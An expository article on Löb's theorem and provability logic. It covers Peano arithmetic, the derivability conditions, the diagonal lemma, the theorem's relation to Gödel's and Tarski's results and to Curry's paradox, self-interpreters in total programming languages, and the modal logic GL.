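# Löb's theorem and provability logic: what a formal system can establish about its own soundness

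## Arithmetic that talks about its own proofs

Löb's theorem is a result in mathematical logic about formal theories that can describe their own proofs. Martin Hugo Löb published it in 1955, answering a question Leon Henkin had raised three years earlier. For every sentence φ in the language of a theory of the natural numbers such as Peano arithmetic, another sentence in that language expresses that φ has a proof in the theory. The language can therefore also express the conditional "if φ has a proof, then φ". All these conditionals are true if the theory proves no falsehoods, but Löb showed that the theory proves such a conditional only when it already proves φ.

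Provability logic grew out of this result in the early 1970s. It is a modal logic (a logic of operators such as "necessarily") whose operator means "it is provable that", and it sets out the laws for that operator. More recently, the theorem has appeared in models of agents that rewrite their own code and of programs that cooperate after reading one another's source code.

The theorem is short and easy to misread, mostly because people easily confuse "provable", "true" and "consistent" in ordinary speech.

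### Peano arithmetic and its models

A formal theory has axioms and rules of inference, and a machine can check whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. Its language has the symbols 0, S (for "plus one"), + and ×, along with the usual logical vocabulary. The number 2 has the name SS0, and logicians call such names numerals.

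A handful of PA's axioms fix elementary behaviour: 0 is not the successor of anything, different numbers have different successors, and addition and multiplication obey their recursion equations (x + 0 = x, x + Sy = S(x + y), and similarly for ×). The remaining axioms are the instances of induction,

A(0) ∧ ∀x(A(x) → A(Sx)) → ∀x A(x),

one for each formula A(x) of the language. There are infinitely many of them, but a machine can recognise one when it meets one.

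Heck (2022), in *Formal Background for the Incompleteness and Undefinability Theorems*, uses an example to show what induction adds. Without induction, the elementary axioms, plus one saying that every number except 0 is a successor, form a weak theory called Robinson arithmetic, or Q. The example adds one extra object, Augustus Caesar, to the natural numbers. Caesar is his own successor, and any sum that involves Caesar equals Caesar. With a suitable rule for products, every axiom of Q holds in this structure, but "no number is its own successor" is false in it. So Q does not prove ∀x(x ≠ Sx), although it does prove 0 ≠ S0, S0 ≠ SS0 and every later case. PA proves the general statement by a two-line induction. This gap between proving each case and proving the generalisation comes up several times below, where it matters more.

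A model of a theory is a structure in which all the theory's axioms are true. The standard model of PA, written N, is the natural numbers with the usual successor, addition and multiplication. Unqualified, "true" means true in N. PA's axioms are true in N and its rules preserve truth, so all its theorems are true. This argument takes place outside PA and uses a notion of truth that PA's language lacks.

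Induction excludes Caesar, but it cannot exclude every extra element, so PA has models other than N. By Gödel's completeness theorem (a different result from his incompleteness theorems), a theory proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in all the theory's models. If PA leaves a sentence undecided, then, the sentence is true in one model and false in another, and N can be only one of the two. The others are nonstandard models. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains, such a model contains a copy of the natural numbers followed by "infinite" elements to which no numeral refers. In a nonstandard model, "some x has property P" can be true even when nothing in that copy has P, because one of the extra elements does.

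### From proofs to numbers

PA's language is about numbers. To make it about proofs as well, Gödel assigned a number to every expression, much as a computer stores text. Heck uses an especially clear code, in which the symbols of the language correspond to the hexadecimal digits 1 to f. The symbol 0 becomes b and the equals sign becomes f, so the formula 0 = 0 becomes bfb, which is 3067 in decimal. No symbol uses the digit 0, so it can serve as a comma between formulas. The sequence "∀x(x = x), 0 = 0" becomes 4919f920bfb. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, so it has a number too. Other codes would work just as well, provided that a machine can both encode expressions and decode their numbers. The notation ⌜φ⌝ stands for the numeral of φ's code.

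Checking a proof is mechanical, so there is an algorithm that takes two numbers n and m and decides whether n codes a correct PA proof of the formula with code m. Even the weak theory Q can mirror any such algorithm. There is accordingly an arithmetical formula Prf(x, y) that behaves as follows:

- if n codes a proof of φ, PA proves Prf(n, ⌜φ⌝);
- if n does not code a proof of φ, PA proves ¬Prf(n, ⌜φ⌝).

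The provability predicate Prov(y) is the formula ∃x Prf(x, y), which means "some number codes a proof of y". The box notation □φ is shorthand for Prov(⌜φ⌝). The notation is slightly misleading, as the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* notes, because □φ contains the numeral for φ's code, not φ itself.

PA can prove or refute every instance of Prf, but not every instance of Prov. If φ has a proof, PA proves □φ. If φ has no proof, PA refutes each candidate number individually, but it need not prove ¬□φ, which rules out all the candidates at once. □φ is a Σ1 sentence, which means it has a block of existential quantifiers ("there is a number such that") followed by a condition that a finite computation can check. When a Σ1 sentence is true, some ordinary number witnesses it, and PA can verify the witness by calculation. Hence PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, but it cannot refute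 every false one.

In N, the sentence □φ is true exactly when PA proves φ. In a nonstandard model, □φ can be true even if PA does not prove φ, because the element that makes it true may be infinite and not code an actual proof.

### The derivability conditions

Löb's argument needs only three facts about the box. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had used a clumsier list in their 1939 proof of Gödel's second theorem; Löb's paper introduced the version now in use, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives in this order (some authors swap the last two):

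1. If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
2. PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. PA proves □φ → □□φ.

The first holds because any proof of φ has a specific code n. PA can prove Prf(n, ⌜φ⌝) by calculation, and therefore proves that some number codes a proof of φ.

For the second, a proof of φ → ψ followed by a proof of φ, with ψ added as a last line, is a proof of ψ. In terms of codes, this construction is an operation on numbers, and PA can prove that it always produces the code of a proof of ψ from the codes of the other two proofs.

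The third condition is the first formalized inside PA. To prove it, one has to carry out the reasoning behind condition 1 within PA, for an arbitrary proof rather than a particular one with a known code. *The Unprovability of Consistency* puts the length of this proof at about a dozen tedious pages and refers the reader to George Boolos's *The Logic of Provability* for the details. The proof is possible because □φ is a Σ1 sentence, so if it is true, a calculation will confirm it, and PA can prove this about its own calculations.

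A formula can meet the three conditions without having anything to do with proof. One exercise in that chapter is to show that "x codes a sentence" meets all three. A formula can also pick out exactly the provable sentences and still fail the conditions. J. Barkley Rosser's variant of Prov means roughly "there is a proof of φ, and no proof of ¬φ has a smaller code". If PA is consistent, Rosser's predicate is true of the same sentences as Prov. But PA proves the consistency statement written with Rosser's predicate, which a consistent PA could not do if the predicate met the conditions. The choice of formula to express provability therefore matters, even between formulas that are true of the same sentences.

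### The diagonal lemma

The remaining tool is a way to build sentences that refer to themselves. The diagonal lemma states that for every formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that

PA proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

D is a fixed point of A. An English example shows how the construction works. Filling the blank in a phrase with the phrase's own quotation usually gives an ordinary sentence, as when "___ is short" becomes "'___ is short' is short". But the phrase "the result of filling the blank in ___ with its own quotation has no proof" mentions this very operation. When its blank is filled with its own quotation, the subject of the resulting sentence refers to that sentence itself.

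The arithmetical version runs the same way. Let d be the function that takes the code of a formula B(x) to the code of B(⌜B(x)⌝), the sentence that results from putting the formula's own numeral in place of x. It is computable. Pretend for a moment that PA has a symbol for it, and let C(x) be the formula ¬Prov(d(x)). Now put C's own numeral in place of x:

G is the sentence ¬Prov(d(⌜C⌝)).

What is d(⌜C⌝)? By definition, it is the code of the sentence obtained from C by inserting C's own numeral, and that sentence is G. PA verifies the equation d(⌜C⌝) = ⌜G⌝ by calculation, and replacing equals by equals gives

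PA proves G ↔ ¬□G.

Heck calls this the "somewhat dishonest" proof because the language of arithmetic has no symbol for d, so an honest proof must use a formula instead. Boolos once had a graduate student write out that formula in primitive notation, and it took about six pages.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises some caution about the common reading of G as "I am not provable". The lemma gives an equivalence that PA proves, so the two sides have the same truth value, but they need not be the same sentence or have the same meaning. Everything that follows needs only the equivalence.

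G is also Gödel's example of a sentence that PA can neither prove nor disprove. If PA proved G, it would also prove □G by condition 1 and ¬□G by the equivalence, so it would be inconsistent. Since PA is consistent, it does not prove G. Thus ¬□G is true, and by the equivalence so is G. Since PA proves only truths, it does not prove ¬G either.

Condition 1 concerns only sentences that PA proves. A common mistake is to read it as the claim that PA proves φ → □φ for every φ. This fails for G. Since G is true and □G is false, G → □G is false, and PA does not prove it.

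### Consistent, and wrong

A theory is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction. If ⊥ is a refutable sentence such as 0 = 1, then the arithmetical sentence ¬□⊥, also written Con(PA), expresses PA's consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA does not prove Con(PA) if PA is consistent.

Soundness is stronger than consistency. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true in N. (Logicians also call a system of rules "sound" when it preserves truth in every model, and PA's rules are sound in that sense whatever the axioms.) Soundness for Σ1 sentences, also known as 1-consistency, lies between consistency and soundness. It means that the theory proves no false sentence of the form "there is a number such that", followed by a checkable condition.

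If a consistent theory extending PA proves a universal claim of the form "every number passes this check", where the check is a calculation, then the claim is true. If it were false, some number would fail the check, and the calculation showing this could be turned into a proof in the theory. The theory would then prove both the claim and its negation, so it would be inconsistent. Consistency does not guarantee that the existential claims a theory proves are true. The standard example is a theory formed by adding a single false axiom to PA.

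Let T be PA + ¬Con(PA), that is, PA with the extra axiom □⊥. If adding ¬A to a theory produces a contradiction, then the theory proves A. PA does not prove Con(PA), so T is consistent.

T is also unsound, and at the lowest possible level, because its extra axiom is the false Σ1 sentence "some number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1". Yet T proves, for each number separately, that it does not code such a proof. Gödel called a theory ω-inconsistent if it proves that an example exists but refutes every candidate. No contradiction follows, because a formal proof is finite and can use only finitely many of these refutations.

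T is consistent, so it has models, and they are all nonstandard because □⊥ is false in N. In each model, some infinite element satisfies Prf(x, ⌜⊥⌝), the arithmetical formula for "x codes a proof of 0 = 1", but no finite sequence of formulas corresponds to that element.

The example is stranger with T's own provability predicate, □_T, in place of PA's. Every PA proof is also a T proof, and PA can prove this. T therefore proves □_T⊥, the sentence that expresses T's own inconsistency, even though T is consistent. Since a contradiction implies everything, T also proves □_Tφ for every φ. □_T still satisfies all three derivability conditions, because they require a theory to prove a fair amount of arithmetic but don't require the existential claims it proves to be true.

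The converse of condition 1 is the rule that if a theory proves □φ, then it proves φ. The rule is valid for PA because □φ is a Σ1 sentence, PA proves only true Σ1 sentences, and □φ is true only if φ has a proof. Consistency alone does not make the rule valid, since T is consistent and proves □_T⊥ but not ⊥. Popescu and Traytel checked the dependencies by machine in *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant* and found that, for the natural provability predicate, the converse seems to need either soundness in the standard model or at least ω-consistency.

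A theory whose Σ1 theorems are all true can still be unsound, because it may prove a false sentence in which "for every" and "there is" alternate. Full soundness covers sentences of every degree of complexity, and PA's language cannot express it in a single sentence.

### Why soundness does not fit into one sentence

The obvious way to express PA's soundness in arithmetic would be

∀x(Prov(x) → True(x)),

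Stating "whatever is provable is true" in the language of arithmetic requires a formula True(x) that holds of exactly the codes of true sentences, and Alfred Tarski's theorem shows that the language has no such formula.

The proof formalizes the liar paradox, using the diagonal lemma in place of the phrase "this sentence". Any adequate truth predicate must satisfy True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every sentence φ. Suppose that some consistent theory containing PA proves all of these equivalences for a formula True(x) in its own language. The diagonal lemma, applied to ¬True(x), gives a sentence λ for which the theory proves λ ↔ ¬True(⌜λ⌝). The theory also proves λ ↔ True(⌜λ⌝), so it proves True(⌜λ⌝) ↔ ¬True(⌜λ⌝), which is a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) presents the argument in much this form.

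The same contradiction follows if we require only that the equivalences be true, not that PA prove them, because PA proves the fixed-point equivalence for λ, which is therefore true in N. So no arithmetical formula defines the set of arithmetical truths. Prov does define the set of provable sentences, so provability and truth cannot coincide, and given that everything provable is true, some truth must lack a proof. Gödel discovered incompleteness this way in 1930, while he was trying to prove the consistency of analysis within arithmetic. He constructed the undecidable sentence afterwards, partly because many philosophers around him in Vienna distrusted the notion of truth.

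There are partial ways out. Truth for sentences up to a fixed complexity is definable in arithmetic, and a richer language can define truth for all of arithmetic, though not for itself. Within PA's own language, the usual substitute for the missing sentence is the reflection schema, the collection of all sentences

□φ → φ,

one for each φ. The schema avoids the truth predicate by a simple device. Where one would like to write "φ is true", it has φ. Every instance is true in N: either PA proves φ, and then φ is true, or PA does not, and then □φ is false and the conditional holds trivially. The instance for ⊥ is □⊥ → ⊥, which is just ¬□⊥, or Con(PA). So PA does not prove all the instances. The instances for Σ1 sentences together express Σ1-soundness. For the theory T above, adding the corresponding schema would be fatal, because T proves □_T⊥, and with □_T⊥ → ⊥ the contradiction arrives in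 one step.

A schema is weaker than a general statement. For example, PA proves, for each number n, that n does not code a proof of ⊥, but it does not prove Con(PA), the sentence "no number codes a proof of ⊥". That general statement can at least be expressed in the language of PA, while for reflection there is no general statement in the language to prove.

The second derivability condition also looks like a schema, with one theorem for each pair φ and ψ, but it can be written as a single sentence that PA proves: for all x and y, if the conditional from x to y has a proof and x has a proof, then y has a proof. This is possible because φ and ψ occur only inside boxes, where codes stand in for them, and codes are numbers that PA can quantify over. In □φ → φ, the second φ stands outside the box, so a quantifier over codes can cover only the first occurrence. Covering both would require a formula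 that turns the code of any sentence back into the assertion of that sentence, and Tarski's theorem shows that no formula can do this.

The sentence "for every φ, PA proves □φ → φ" does not state PA's soundness. PA's language can express it because it is a claim about codes, but it is false, as the instance for ⊥ shows. Adding every instance of □φ → φ as an axiom does not yield the general statement that every provable sentence is true either. A proof is finite and uses only finitely many instances, so it can pass from "φ has a proof" to φ for particular sentences that one can list, but not from "this unspecified sentence has a proof" to "this unspecified sentence is true".

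Whenever PA proves φ, it also proves □φ → φ, because a conditional with a provable consequent is itself provable. PA therefore proves the instance for 2 + 2 = 4, but we learn nothing more about PA's reliability from that instance than from the proof of 2 + 2 = 4 itself.

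## Löb's theorem and its proof

### Henkin's question

Gödel's sentence G is provably equivalent to its own unprovability, and PA neither proves nor refutes it. In 1952 Leon Henkin published a question in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* about a sentence that instead expresses its own provability, referring to itself by its code q. He asked whether such a sentence is provable or independent in a standard formal system adequate for arithmetic.

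Let H be a sentence for which PA proves H ↔ □H. The reasoning that settled G does not settle H, because H is true if PA proves it and false if PA does not, with no apparent contradiction in either case. Henkin did not list the third possibility, that the system refutes his sentence. Halbach and Visser (2014), in *The Henkin Sentence*, suggest that he had probably ruled it out. A theory that refutes H also proves ¬□H, which says that H is unprovable. Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, proving ¬□H amounts to proving the theory's own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem no consistent theory of this kind can do that.

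Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on the formula used to express provability. He counted a formula P(x) as expressing provability if the system proves P(⌜φ⌝) exactly when it proves φ. Henkin supplied the simplest examples. Let P(x) be "x is provable and x is not q", where q is chosen by self-reference to be the code of P(q). The system refutes P(q), because P(q) implies that q is not q. P still meets Kreisel's condition, since the only sentence it excludes is P(q), which is unprovable. If P(x) is instead "x is provable or x is q", with q again the code of P(q), the system proves P(q) because q = q.

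In a review the next year, Henkin objected that "provable or equal to q" is a different proposition from "provable", even if the two hold of the same sentences. He added that Kreisel had left the question open for the standard formula.

In *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, Löb (1955) showed that, for the standard provability formula, the sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. This holds regardless of the coding or how one builds the sentence. That could not have been assumed in advance, since Halbach and Visser point out that the status of the sentence that asserts its own truth as a Σ1 sentence does vary with the coding and the method of diagonalization.

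Löb's task was also easier than Kreisel's in one respect. To defend the answer "it depends", Kreisel needed his odd formulas to really express provability, whereas Löb needed only some properties that every reasonable provability formula has. It doesn't matter if a few unreasonable formulas have them too. Henkin's refutable example lacks one of these properties, the second derivability condition.

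Kreisel's condition is too weak for Löb's theorem. In *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, Bailitis, Kirst and Forster (2025) tried to shorten a machine-checked proof by assuming a form of Church's thesis, the principle that every function is computable. The assumption quickly yields a formula that meets Kreisel's condition, and Gödel's first theorem and Tarski's theorem follow from it. Löb's theorem does not follow, because it requires certain facts about provability to be provable in PA itself.

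### The proof from a fixed point

Löb's first draft dealt only with Henkin's sentence. A referee suggested the general formulation, and many years later Henkin confirmed to Visser that he had been the referee. The general result is this:

**Löb's theorem.** If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

The proof applies the diagonal lemma to the formula Prov(x) → φ to get a sentence ψ that is provably equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". Each line below is a theorem of PA. Löb's paper lists five conditions on provability, but the three from the previous section suffice.

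| Line | Theorem of PA | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | condition 1, applied to one half of line 1 |
| 3 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | condition 2, from line 2 |
| 4 | □(□ψ → φ) → (□□ψ → □φ) | condition 2 |
| 5 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □ψ → □□ψ | condition 3 |
| 7 | □ψ → □φ | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □φ → φ | the hypothesis |
| 9 | □ψ → φ | lines 7 and 8 |
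| 10 | ψ | line 9 and the other half of line 1 |
| 11 | □ψ | condition 1, applied to line 10 |
| 12 | φ | lines 9 and 11 |

Lines 1 to 7 hold for every φ and show that if ψ is provable, so is φ. The hypothesis is used only at line 8, to get from "φ is provable" to φ. Line 9 is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ. PA therefore also proves that ψ is provable, and φ follows by line 9.

Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question as a special case. If PA proves H ↔ □H, it proves □H → H, and by the theorem it proves H. H is therefore provable and true, which rules out the other possibility, that it is unprovable and false.

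Löb's theorem cannot be compressed into the single implication (□φ → φ) → φ, because PA does not prove every instance of it. With ⊥ for φ, the implication is equivalent to □⊥, which is false. Adapting the proof to this implication fails at line 11. Condition 1 applies only to theorems, and line 10 is a theorem only because PA *proves* the hypothesis. If the hypothesis were merely true, or a temporary assumption within a proof, Condition 1 would not let us put a box in front of ψ.

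Read as a rule, the theorem is a method of proof. One participant in the online discussion *Löb's theorem simply shows that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own soundness* compares it to complete induction. When proving something for every number, one may assume that it holds for all smaller numbers; when proving φ in PA, one may assume that φ is provable. What one may not assume is φ. The post *Open technical problem* puts it in terms of belief: if reasoners believe that believing a prophecy would make it come true, they will believe the prophecy. The same post asks for a proof in which the proof refers to itself and no sentence like ψ is needed, on the grounds that people are more used to documents that refer to themselves than to sentences that do. (Versions of the theorem that bound the length of proofs also exist; programs that must stop searching at some point need them.)

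### The theorem inside PA

The statement "if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ" is itself a claim about proofs, so arithmetic can express it. The internalised form is

□(□φ → φ) → □φ,

and PA proves it for every φ. One way to show this is to formalize the twelve lines. Halbach and Visser give a neater argument that gets the internalised form out of the rule. Call the formula above χ. The plan is to show that PA proves □χ → χ and then to apply Löb's theorem to χ.

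Suppose, inside PA, that □χ and □(□φ → φ) both hold. Condition 3 applied to □(□φ → φ) gives □□(□φ → φ). Since χ is □(□φ → φ) → □φ, condition 2 applied to □χ then gives □□φ. Condition 2 applied to □(□φ → φ) gives □φ. PA therefore proves □χ → χ, and hence χ.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Löb with the internalised form as well as the rule, but his paper states and proves only the rule.

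The rule and the internalised form are equivalent when all three conditions hold, but not necessarily when condition 3 is weakened. Suppose that the theory proves only □φ → □□□φ in place of □φ → □□φ. The rule still holds, by nearly the same proof with a fixed point of □□ψ → φ instead. The internalised form may fail, so a theory can obey Löb's theorem without proving that it does. *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (2025) reports Kurahashi's result that the weakened condition corresponds exactly to the weaker principle □(□□φ → φ) → □φ.

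*Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) contains machine-checked proofs of both forms. The proofs apply to any provability predicate with the required properties, so they do not depend on PA's particular axioms. Any theory that contains PA and whose axioms a machine can recognise has such a predicate.

### Gödel's second theorem, in both directions

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem covers every consistent theory of this kind, not only PA. He announced it in 1931 and promised a detailed proof, but never gave one. The details first appeared in Hilbert and Bernays's 1939 monograph, according to *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics* (2016).

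The proof carries out inside PA the argument that G has no proof if PA is consistent. Suppose □G. Condition 3 gives □□G. Since PA proves G → ¬□G, conditions 1 and 2 give □¬□G. Together, □□G and □¬□G mean that PA proves both □G and its negation, so □⊥ follows. PA therefore proves □G → □⊥, or equivalently Con(PA) → ¬□G. Since ¬□G is equivalent to G in PA, if PA proved Con(PA), it would also prove G, which a consistent PA does not.

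This yields a second proof of Löb's theorem, with no new self-referential sentence. Suppose that PA proves □φ → φ. Then:

1. PA proves ¬φ → ¬□φ, the contrapositive.
2. Let U be PA with ¬φ as an extra axiom. U proves ¬□φ.
3. A contradiction follows from ¬φ in PA exactly when PA proves φ. PA can prove this equivalence, so "U is consistent" and ¬□φ are provably equivalent.
4. U therefore proves its own consistency.
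5. By the second incompleteness theorem, U is inconsistent.
6. Adding ¬φ to PA produces a contradiction, so PA proves φ.

Many people find this version easier to believe. Once we assume that φ is false, □φ → φ, which expresses trust in proofs of φ, becomes a consistency claim.

Conversely, Löb's theorem implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. When φ is ⊥, the hypothesis □φ → φ is Con(PA), so if PA proves its own consistency, it proves ⊥. Substituting ⊥ for φ in the internalised form and taking the contrapositive gives Con(PA) → ¬□Con(PA). PA therefore proves its own second incompleteness theorem, though it cannot prove the antecedent, Con(PA).

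This is not circular, because both theorems have independent proofs, and one would be enough. The two proofs are closely related. When φ is ⊥, the fixed point ψ ↔ (□ψ → ⊥) is Gödel's G ↔ ¬□G, and line 7 of the table is □G → □⊥. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) treats Löb's theorem as a direct extension of Gödel's and notes that a course could instead prove Löb's first. *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Godel's Second Incompleteness* (2015), which starts from Gödel's theorem, also observes that nearly the same reasoning gives Löb's stronger result.

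Löb's theorem goes further than Gödel's 1933 remark that reflection cannot hold as a general law for provability in a formal system containing arithmetic, because one instance of it implies consistency. If PA refutes φ, then □φ → φ is equivalent to Con(PA), so by the second incompleteness theorem PA does not prove it. Gödel's remark leaves open whether PA proves □φ → φ when it neither proves nor refutes φ, and some such sentences are true. For example, the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem is a true statement of combinatorics that PA does not prove. By Löb's theorem, PA does not even prove that *if* it had a proof of this statement, the statement would be true.

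### Curry's paradox

Löb ended his paper with a paradox. Let A be any sentence, and consider "If this sentence is true, then so is A." Suppose that the sentence is true. Then what it states holds, and its antecedent holds by supposition, so A is true. This shows that if the sentence is true, then so is A. That conditional is the sentence itself, so the sentence is true, and hence A is true. Since A was arbitrary, the same argument would show that every sentence is true.

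The argument is now called Curry's paradox. Unlike the liar paradox, it does not use the word "not", and Löb suggested it as a test for inconsistency in formal systems that have no negation sign. *Löb's Theorem* (Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein, 2016) uses "Santa Claus exists" as the sentence A.

The fixed point in Löb's proof is Curry's sentence with "provable" in place of "true". Side by side, the two derivations look like this:

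| | Naive truth | Provability in PA |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | C ↔ (True(⌜C⌝) → A) | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) |
| Suppose | True(⌜C⌝) | □ψ |
| Unpack | C, and so True(⌜C⌝) → A | □(□ψ → φ), still inside a box |
| Combine with the supposition | A | □φ, by way of □□ψ |
| Drop the supposition | True(⌜C⌝) → A | □ψ → □φ |
| Finish | C, then True(⌜C⌝), then A | nothing more without □φ → φ |

The derivations differ at the row marked "Unpack". Curry's argument infers C from True(⌜C⌝), because on the naive view whatever is true is so. PA cannot make the corresponding inference from □ψ to ψ if φ is unprovable. It proves □ψ → ψ only if it proves ψ, and if it proves ψ, it also proves □ψ and hence φ. PA can therefore only continue to reason about what is provable, and it derives □φ.

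The other half of the truth schema, from C to True(⌜C⌝), causes no difficulty. Curry's argument uses it only at the end, on a sentence already proved, and condition 1 allows the same step with provability in place of truth.

Löb's hypothesis restores the missing step, from □φ to φ, for one sentence at a time. If PA proves □φ → φ for a particular φ, the reasoning of the paradox becomes a valid proof of φ. Truth was supposed to be a formula that met the three conditions and for which PA proved every instance of reflection. With such a formula, the same reasoning would prove every sentence, and PA would be inconsistent.

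### Asserting one's own soundness

A popular gloss on Löb's theorem is that a mathematical system cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent. A milder version, the title of the discussion mentioned above, is that PA cannot prove its own soundness. This version is true but weaker than the theorem, because it follows from PA's failure to prove a single instance of soundness, whereas the theorem settles every instance. A participant in that discussion objects that the theorem implies this version, but not the reverse.

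A theory that contains PA and proves its own reflection schema is inconsistent, whatever its other axioms are. Let S be such a theory, with its own provability predicate □_S, so that S proves □_Sφ → φ for every φ. By Löb's theorem applied to S, S proves every φ. A single instance is enough for inconsistency if S refutes φ, as it does when φ is 2 + 2 = 5. We can construct such a theory using the diagonal lemma, which allows a list of axioms to refer to itself. Let S consist of PA together with all the sentences □_Sφ → φ, where □_S covers proofs that use these same axioms.

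Adding to PA the statement that PA is sound is a different move, and it is harmless, though people also take the gloss as a warning against it. Let PA₁ be PA plus every instance of □φ → φ, where □ still means provability in PA. Each new axiom is true in N, as the previous section showed, so all of PA₁'s theorems are true in N and PA₁ is consistent. It is also stronger than PA, since it proves Con(PA).

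In PA₁, □ still means provability in PA, so the new axioms concern only proofs from PA's axioms, not proofs that use the new ones. Write □₁ for provability in PA₁. This predicate satisfies the three conditions, so by Löb's theorem PA₁ proves □₁φ → φ only if it proves φ. In particular, PA₁ does not prove its own consistency, □₁⊥ → ⊥. Adding the schema □₁φ → φ to PA₁ gives a theory PA₂, which has the same limitation with respect to its own provability predicate, □₂.

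| Theory | Schema among its axioms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PA | none | sound; proves □φ → φ only for its own theorems |
| PA₁ | □φ → φ, for proofs in PA | sound; proves □₁φ → φ only for its own theorems |
| S | □_Sφ → φ, for proofs in S itself | inconsistent |

The argument that PA₁ is consistent assumed that PA is sound. Consistency alone would not have been enough, as PA + ¬Con(PA) showed. In that case, however, the inconsistency arises because the theory already proves a falsehood, which the schema contradicts.

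So a better gloss would be that no consistent theory of this kind proves the reflection schema for its own proofs, though one can always extend a sound theory to a new theory that proves the schema for the old theory's proofs. The restriction to theories of this kind is needed because the argument uses all three conditions. The argument doesn't apply to Rosser's predicate, and *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) includes an exercise on why one can expect condition 2 to fail for that predicate.

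### Programs that run their own language

Löb's theorem also has an interpretation in computing. Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, a proposition is a type of data, and a proof of it is a program that terminates and returns a value of that type. An implication is a function type, and the false proposition ⊥ is the empty type, which has no values.

On this reading, □φ becomes □X, which Gross and colleagues take to be the type of syntax trees, or source code, for programs of type X. A function of type □X → X is then an interpreter, since it takes a program's code and returns the value the program computes. The reflection schema, with one instance for each X, is a self-interpreter for the whole language.

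Now suppose the language is total, meaning that all its programs terminate, and that Löb's theorem holds in it. If an interpreter of type □X → X can be written in the language, so can a program of type X. When X is the empty type, a self-interpreter would therefore yield a program that terminates and returns a value of a type with no values, which is impossible. Hence a total language in which Löb's theorem holds has no self-interpreter. Ordinary languages such as Python can interpret themselves, but they are not total.

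Gross and colleagues checked this in Agda, a programming language and proof assistant. Their smallest example is a toy language whose only way of forming a program is Löb's theorem, and they show in twelve lines that it is consistent if Agda is. This shows that one can add the theorem without contradiction to a language with a suitably simple interpretation, not that the theorem holds in every language. In a larger example, they assume type-level quines, which are programs built around a copy of their own source code, and use them in place of the diagonal lemma to derive the theorem in about a hundred lines.

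In the code, Agda is the stronger theory and the toy language is the weaker one. Agda proves that the toy language has no program of type ⊥ by interpreting any supposed program of that type. It also proves that the toy language has no program of type □⊥ → ⊥, which would be the toy language's own proof of its consistency.

Their account of Curry's paradox is computational too. If one tries to build the Santa Claus sentence with a function that evaluates code in place of □, the program must evaluate its own source to find out which type the sentence stands for. That requires the same evaluation again, so the program never stops. With □, nothing needs to be evaluated, because the type refers to the code without running it. Krishnaswami (2016), in *Löb's theorem is (almost) the Y combinator*, finds a related pattern in the theorem's proof, which has nearly the same structure as the derivation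 of the Y combinator. The Y combinator is the standard device for defining recursive functions in a language without built-in recursion.

The proviso that the language must validate the theorem matters for Fω, a total language for which Brown and Palsberg published a self-interpreter in 2016. In discussion with Brown, Gross and colleagues traced the apparent conflict with Löb's theorem to the way the interpreter represents code. The interpreter has no separate syntax for types and classifies pieces of code by the types of the surrounding language, not by codes for those types. With this representation, the analogue of Löb's theorem either has a form that the formalization cannot accept or requires a general fixed-point operator, which would make the system inconsistent. The theorem therefore does not carry over to Fω, so the self-interpreter is not a counterexample to it.

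## GL, the logic of what arithmetic proves about provability

The derivability conditions and Löb's theorem hold for every sentence φ, so we can treat them as laws of the box and study them without arithmetic, much as modal logicians study laws of necessity. The resulting logic is called GL, after Gödel and Löb. Solovay (1976), in *Provability interpretations of modal logic*, proved that if PA proves a law about its own provability, and GL's language can express that law, then GL proves it too.

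### Axioms, rules and translation

The formulas of GL consist of letters p, q, r and so on, the symbol ⊥, the usual connectives and □. The formula ◇A abbreviates ¬□¬A. When □ means provability in PA, ◇A means that A is consistent with PA. The axioms are all formulas of these forms:

- propositional tautologies;
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B), the distribution axiom;
- □(□A → A) → □A, Löb's axiom.

GL has two inference rules. Modus ponens lets one infer B from A and A → B, and necessitation lets one infer □A from A. Like derivability condition 1, necessitation applies only to theorems, so it does not make p → □p a theorem.

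According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Löb's axiom first appeared as a modal principle in a 1963 paper by Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which had nothing to do with arithmetic.

A realization assigns an arithmetical sentence to each letter of a modal formula. To translate the formula into arithmetic, we replace each letter with its assigned sentence and each □A with Prov applied to the code of A's translation, leaving ⊥ and the connectives as they are. PA proves the translation of □p → p if p stands for 2 + 2 = 4, but not if p stands for ⊥. A modal formula is *always provable* if PA proves its translation under every realization, so □p → p is not always provable.

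Every theorem of GL is always provable. The distribution axiom translates into derivability condition 2, Löb's axiom translates into the internalised form of Löb's theorem, and necessitation corresponds to condition 1. PA also proves all tautologies and is closed under modus ponens.

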